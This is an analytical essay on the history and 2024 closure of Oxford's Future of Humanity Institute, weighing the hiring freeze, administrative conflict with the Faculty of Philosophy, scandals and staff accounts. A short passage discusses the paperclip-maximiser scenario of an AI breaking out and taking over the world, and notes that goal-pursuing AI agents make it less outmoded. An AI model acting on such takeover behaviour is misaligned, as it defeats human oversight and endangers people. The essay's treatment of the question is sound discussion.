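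The wording of the question made a large difference. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every job, the date given a 50% chance was 122 years away instead of 45, although the questions were logically similar. Sandberg thinks such surveys are more useful as a record of what AI researchers believe than as forecasts. Respondents in 2016 also thought it would take roughly 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, to automate the job of an AI researcher. That looks much too long in 2026, when AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code. Follow-up surveys in 2022 and 2023 had already found shorter timelines.

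### Cremer's and Baum's criticisms

Carla Cremer, the former research scholar, told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was "of low quality and maybe even harmful" for understanding global risk. She objects to dividing existential risks into separate categories such as AI, biology and climate, and would rather study how institutions and incentives raise overall risk. Ough gives the example of people who worry about pandemics and promote better protective equipment, when they might ask why society keeps animals in factory farms, in conditions that breed new diseases.

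According to Ough, FHI usually replied that looking for deeper causes is valid but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small institute. This is a reasonable defence of how FHI spent its time, but in making it FHI concedes that something was missing. FHI did study incentives, though, in its work on AI races and the unilateralist's curse, and Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is about what happens when technology outgrows global coordination. Cremer's charge of low quality is harder to assess because she names no papers in the remarks Ough quotes.

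Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute thinks more highly of the research. He says Bostrom and FHI have backed up their fame with serious study, unlike some celebrated authors who write about humanity's fate. But he considers the paperclip maximiser outdated, because AI seems to be developing into many systems rather than one that breaks out and takes over the world. He told Ough that it would be "a little harsh" to call the older forecast a mistake, and that events might yet make it look right again.

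The state of AI in 2026 supports both halves of that judgement. There are many competing systems, as Baum expected, but companies have also built AI agents that pursue goals through long tasks with little supervision. None of these agents is close to taking over the world, but they make the paperclip story less outmoded than it would be if AI only answered questions, because the story is about what a system might do in pursuit of a goal somebody gave it.

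### What FHI changed, and where its people went

FHI may also have made the danger worse. Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk, and Ough wonders whether people like him would have been less aware of the power of advanced AI without the book. If so, the book might be an information hazard by FHI's own definition. It can't have been the only cause of interest in advanced AI, since DeepMind was several years old when it came out, and Altman's praise doesn't show that it changed his plans. The human feedback paper presented its method as a step towards addressing concerns that Bostrom had raised, which is a small piece of evidence on the other side.

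Ough believes that without FHI the world would still have developed AI governance and begun to ask whether AI systems could have feelings, but later and with fewer skilled people. This is plausible, though nobody can check it. Sandberg admits FHI was often not the only early group, and that outside associates largely built some fields. Bostrom told Ough that it was "too early to tell" whether FHI had been good or bad, but he was confident it had helped humanity think about such questions sooner.

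The Centre for the Governance of AI, once part of FHI, has continued since FHI closed, and dozens of former FHI staff work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 after leading alignment work at OpenAI. Ord was at the Oxford Martin School when the article came out, but by 2025 he and Moorhouse were at Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit, independent of the university, that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Armstrong had co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, Drexler was still working on AI strategy, and Sandberg had moved to the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm. In 2024 Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, about life after AI has gone well. He told Ough that he'd had enough of academia, and he now prefers shorter projects to books because he thinks there may not be much time left.

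## The conflict with the Faculty of Philosophy and the closure

The Faculty employed FHI's staff and administered its grants, so FHI could not hire anyone or spend a grant without the Faculty's help. Ough writes that FHI grew larger than the Faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. He gives no headcount for the Faculty, so the size comparison is hard to check, but the Faculty was certainly handling contracts and grants for many people who weren't philosophers.

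The Faculty and FHI also valued different things. Niel Bowerman, FHI's former assistant director, told Ough that the Faculty prized well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI prized "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom complained that the Faculty would hire someone to teach ancient philosophy and replace them 40 years later with someone else to teach the same subject, whereas FHI wanted to be able to change direction.

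In the forum thread on Sandberg's report, one commenter asked why FHI had needed to manage the relationship, since it brought Oxford money and prestige. Another replied that influence and prestige are different. This fits Bowerman's account, because a bestseller that changes how technology executives think about AI may do little for a department that counts journal articles. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that FHI had benefited from Oxford's prestige early on and would give Oxford more prestige in the long run than it had gained. If so, the Faculty was doing the paperwork for a benefit that might come much later.

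### The 308 emails and the SIM card

Carrick Flynn needed 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account within the Faculty, after the funder had awarded the money and the university had accepted it. At five minutes each, the emails would have taken about 26 hours. Neither Flynn nor Sandberg gives the grant's size or date or explains what the emails were about, so readers cannot tell how typical the case was or whether a mistake at FHI caused some of the trouble.

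FHI did make mistakes. The university criticized its staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Someone at FHI bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty ended up paying the monthly bill. These lapses were trivial, but each made work for an administrator who had no stake in FHI's mission.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described in the forum thread how he had dealt with this. When he arrived in 2011, his colleagues regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly to explain what FHI wanted to do and work out how to do it. Nearly everything turned out to be possible, though sometimes through a procedure that FHI had been ignoring, which had caused the administrator considerable inconvenience. The administrator was soon working overtime for FHI, and once came in on Easter Monday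 to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's account is better evidence than most of what people say about the conflict, because he reports a remedy he tried rather than a motive he guessed at. He accepts that the remedy might not have worked later, when both sides were angrier. Sandberg also admits that FHI several times badly misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages, and he advises any successor to find friendly local "translators and bridgebuilders".

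### From the new chair to the freeze

Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse after Chris Timpson became the Faculty's chair in 2018. That year FHI also won its largest grant, then the biggest donation in the Faculty's history, and launched the Research Scholars Programme and a doctoral scholarship scheme. Because the new chair and a much heavier administrative load arrived together, we can't tell from the staff's recollections which of them made relations worse. Bostrom would not discuss individuals, but he said that by 2019 or 2020 there were "more rules, dictated limitations, new procedures", and that he wishes he had closed FHI then.

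Some of his staff saw the danger. In a footnote to the book chapter, Ough reports that in 2019 they brainstormed existential risks to FHI itself, listing ideas in a shared document and voting on them. According to one veteran, many people suggested some form of administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. Somebody also warned that too much of FHI's research ended up in private documents that nobody else read, and the list of risks seems to have become another of these. On this account, FHI foresaw its end quite well but didn't act on the forecast, although critics joked that an institute devoted to foresight had failed to foresee its own end. Given that forecast, Ough's description of the freeze as a shock to FHI is a little odd.

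During the first wave of the Covid pandemic in 2020, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting team that gave tailored analysis to officials from several governments and, according to Sandberg, reached 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to expand the project to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world that could warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit meant to spend it on outside software engineers, so he gave up the expansion.

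Ough tells this story after describing the freeze, but a project meant to warn of a second wave probably ran into its obstacle before late 2020. Ordinary procedure alone may therefore have been enough to stop it. In the book, Ough adds that FHI staff thought such delays led to deaths. Nobody has estimated how many, and the number would depend on whether governments had acted on the forecasts.

In late 2020 FHI learned that it could no longer hire staff, take on new research scholars or raise money. Ough writes that the university imposed the hiring freeze, while Sandberg and the closing statement on FHI's website attribute it to the Faculty. No public document settles which account is right, so it remains unclear who wanted FHI to shrink. The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting on the forum, called a departmental freeze on fundraising "extremely unusual".

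The hiring freeze was especially damaging because FHI used short contracts, which had let it take chances on unusual people. If 40 people have contracts of two or three years, ending at evenly spaced times, between 13 and 20 contracts run out every year. Sandberg estimates that FHI extended only about 30% of its contracts. At that rate, it would lose roughly nine to 14 people a year and have to replace them to stay the same size. Under a freeze, it would shrink by that number each year without anyone being dismissed.

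The freeze also affected money FHI had already been awarded, since part of the 2018 grant depended on successful hiring. Sandberg says a large part of the grant was never spent. An anonymous commenter on the forum estimated that FHI still had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020. That is probably too high, because the donors had held back some of the award, but the commenter was right that a ban on fundraising alone would not have forced FHI to close.

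### Decline, 2021 to 2022

FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received. That is understandable, since FHI was using a funder to go over the heads of the people who processed its paperwork.

Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In a gently worded letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some of FHI's allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put little effort into communicating with staff. He argued that FHI had suffered because Bostrom put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the Faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

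Bostrom objects to the leaking of the letter, and he may be right about the harm the leak did. But the letter criticises him for neglecting the Faculty, much as Ó hÉigeartaigh does when describing FHI's early years. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the letter's writer had different jobs at different times, so the criticism probably reflects more than a passing phase or one colleague's grudge.

In 2021, the year the AI governance team left, the rest of FHI moved to Trajan House, a former school on the edge of Oxford, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. University rules barred FHI's staff from using the building's nap room. Boxes stayed unopened for months, and senior people came in less often. Negotiations occasionally lifted the freeze, but by June 2022, when Tanya Singh left, FHI was back to its 2017 size. The Faculty replaced her with an administrator who worked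 a fraction of her hours. In 2022 FHI also lost the ability to update its website.

That summer many people at Trajan House, including some from FHI, were travelling to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give very large sums to longtermist causes. Toby Ord was apparently one of the few who were reluctant to get involved. Then Bankman-Fried's business collapsed, and it emerged that he had defrauded his customers. Ough dates this to October 2022 in both the article and the book, but Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, stopped withdrawals and filed for bankruptcy in November.

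Ough says the scandal damaged the reputation of FHI along with the rest of effective altruism. He doesn't report that FHI received any of Bankman-Fried's money, and the ban on fundraising would have made it hard to accept. The scandal may also have deprived FHI of a potential donor rich enough to fund an institute outside Oxford.

### The 1996 email and the investigation

On 9 January 2023 Sandberg tweeted an apology that Bostrom had written for an old email. Bostrom had learned that Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist turned critic, was about to publish the email, and decided to publish it first.

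Bostrom had sent the email in 1996, when he was 23, to a transhumanist mailing list during a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. He wrote that he liked blunt statements, and gave as an example the claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people, which he said he believed. He denied that this meant he disliked Black people, then used a racist slur to illustrate how he thought most people would hear the claim. Bostrom says he apologised to the list within 24 hours.

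In his 2023 apology, Bostrom wrote, "I completely repudiate this disgusting email." He also wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive capacity. He did not rule out a genetic explanation for the group difference the email asserted, saying that whether genes contributed to such differences was outside his expertise. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and one former member called it "insensitive". Torres and other critics argued that the email and the apology both supported their view that eugenics lay behind longtermism.

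The university suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any FHI work. When the staff asked about FHI's future, the university refused to discuss it with anyone but the director, whom it had just suspended. In August 2023 a university representative wrote to Bostrom, "We do not consider you to be a racist", and accepted that his apology was sincere. He returned to work, but FHI had been without its director for months when it most needed him to negotiate.

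### Attempts at rescue, and the end

FHI's senior staff considered several ways to resolve the conflict. Bostrom could direct the research while a chief executive ran everything else, which would have addressed Cotton-Barratt's main criticism. FHI could also join one of Oxford's colleges or leave the university. It discussed a transfer with the Faculty of Physics, and staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the plan, though Ough gives no evidence for this. Many staff were reluctant to give up Oxford's name, although the governance team had already given it up and was doing well.

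Ough's account then skips to March 2024, when a university IT worker stopped at Lewis Hammond's desk, told him that FHI was closing and asked for his computer back. The scene makes the closure look more sudden than it was. Sandberg records that the Faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, which Ough doesn't mention. Some people had begun to prepare even earlier. A commenter on the forum found that the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a company with a director who had worked at FHI or its neighbour, the Global Priorities Institute, had been registered in August 2023. By the day after the closure, Bostrom's website gave his position as principal researcher at the company.

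FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Ough that the closure was a relief, because he had expected the Faculty to let FHI "bleed out". Ord organised a wake at a pub and said in his eulogy that FHI's death had been "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause.

Oxford gave at least two public explanations. It told Ough and the Oxford Times that it regularly considers the best structures for research and that, after such consideration, "the decision was made" to close FHI. This statement included no thanks and left unclear who had decided. Oxford gave a warmer statement to Daily Nous, a blog read by academic philosophers. As quoted in the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the university called the decision "difficult", said that Oxford had taken it, and thanked the research team. Oxford did not mention the freeze or give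 a reason in either statement, though Bostrom says the university privately told him the reason was a lack of operational capacity.

### Weighing the explanations

The freeze began about two years before Bankman-Fried's collapse and more than two years before Bostrom's email became public, so neither scandal can have caused it. Cotton-Barratt's letter and the move to Trajan House also came too late to have caused it. The press coverage that Ough complains about, which dwelt on effective altruism's scandals, therefore explains little about how FHI's trouble began. The scandals may still have affected the decision of late 2023, which came within months of the end of the investigation. Bostrom says the university told him that the email had nothing to do with it, but a university would have obvious reasons to say so after clearing him.

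The Faculty's lack of administrative capacity is a more serious explanation than FHI's supporters tend to allow. Sandberg, who had no reason to help the Faculty's case, says that this shortage, as well as the freeze, kept FHI from spending its 2018 grant. But the shortage explains the freeze much better than the closure, because FHI had lost most of its staff by late 2023 and must have been far less work to administer than in 2020. The freeze may also have made the shortage worse by keeping FHI from hiring its own administrators, although they might only have made more work for the same few people in the Faculty.

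The former staff are partly right that the Faculty set out to throttle them, since a hiring freeze is meant to limit an organisation. But they have not shown that the Faculty wanted to destroy FHI from the start. It agreed to exceptions and let the institute continue for more than three years, which looks more like an attempt to keep FHI at a manageable size. One former member wondered whether other academics were jealous, but offered no evidence.

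Ó hÉigeartaigh puts most of the blame on Bostrom. On the forum he predicted that "garden variety incompetence" in managing the Faculty would prove the biggest single cause, borrowing the phrase from someone who had wondered whether Oxford was incompetent. He left FHI years before the freeze, but he wrote that he was still working with Oxford to find a solution in 2022, so he knew something of the later years. Flynn divided the blame differently, but he compared his job to being caught between a belt grinder and a bigger belt grinder, which suggests that FHI, too, was hard on its go-betweens. Oliver Habryka at first attacked Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement, but after talking privately to other people from FHI, he became more sympathetic to the view that its story had become one-sided.

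Sandberg's explanation, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, is that Oxford resembles a coral reef full of holes where colourful fish can hide, and that FHI grew too big for its hole. One commenter had heard that the university particularly disliked how many junior people FHI hired for the governance team and the scholars' programme. This was gossip, and another commenter thought it only a small part of the story, but it fits the dates. FHI seems to have been able to neglect the Faculty while it was small, but it grew quickly from 2017 without repairing the relationship, and the freeze followed within about three years. I would put more weight on this combination of growth and neglect than on any one person's malice, though the Faculty's records from 2020 could show this is wrong.

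### The institute that survived, and the new lab

Ough's comparison of FHI with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) seems to support the idea that FHI brought its troubles on itself. GPI, founded in 2018, worked on similar questions and, he notes, had survived under the same Faculty. He describes it as less zany than FHI and "more academically legible". The institute's *History of GPI* supports his description, listing many papers in peer-reviewed journals, 20 academic workshops and a training programme that sent economists to leading universities. GPI also kept its funding. Open Philanthropy supported it in February 2023, when FHI could not raise money, and later recommended another £2,395,000 for its running costs, through Oxford and the charity Effective Ventures Foundation.

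But the Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. Ough repeated the comparison in his book that year, and it was soon out of date. The institute gives no reason for closing, so this isn't evidence that the Faculty closed it too. Still, publishing in the right journals didn't secure it a permanent place at Oxford. Ough's comparison still shows that the university could work, at least for a time, with an institute that shared FHI's interests and main funder. That makes it less likely that hostility to those interests explains the freeze.

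In the book, Ough writes that Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy within four months of closing FHI, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. He assumes that Oxford meant the lab to replace FHI, with new staff and more respect for classical philosophy, but he cites no source for this. A new lab may not need much administration, so the announcement doesn't disprove the university's claim that it lacked the capacity to run FHI. But it does suggest that the Faculty still wanted to do big-picture work on AI, with other people in charge.
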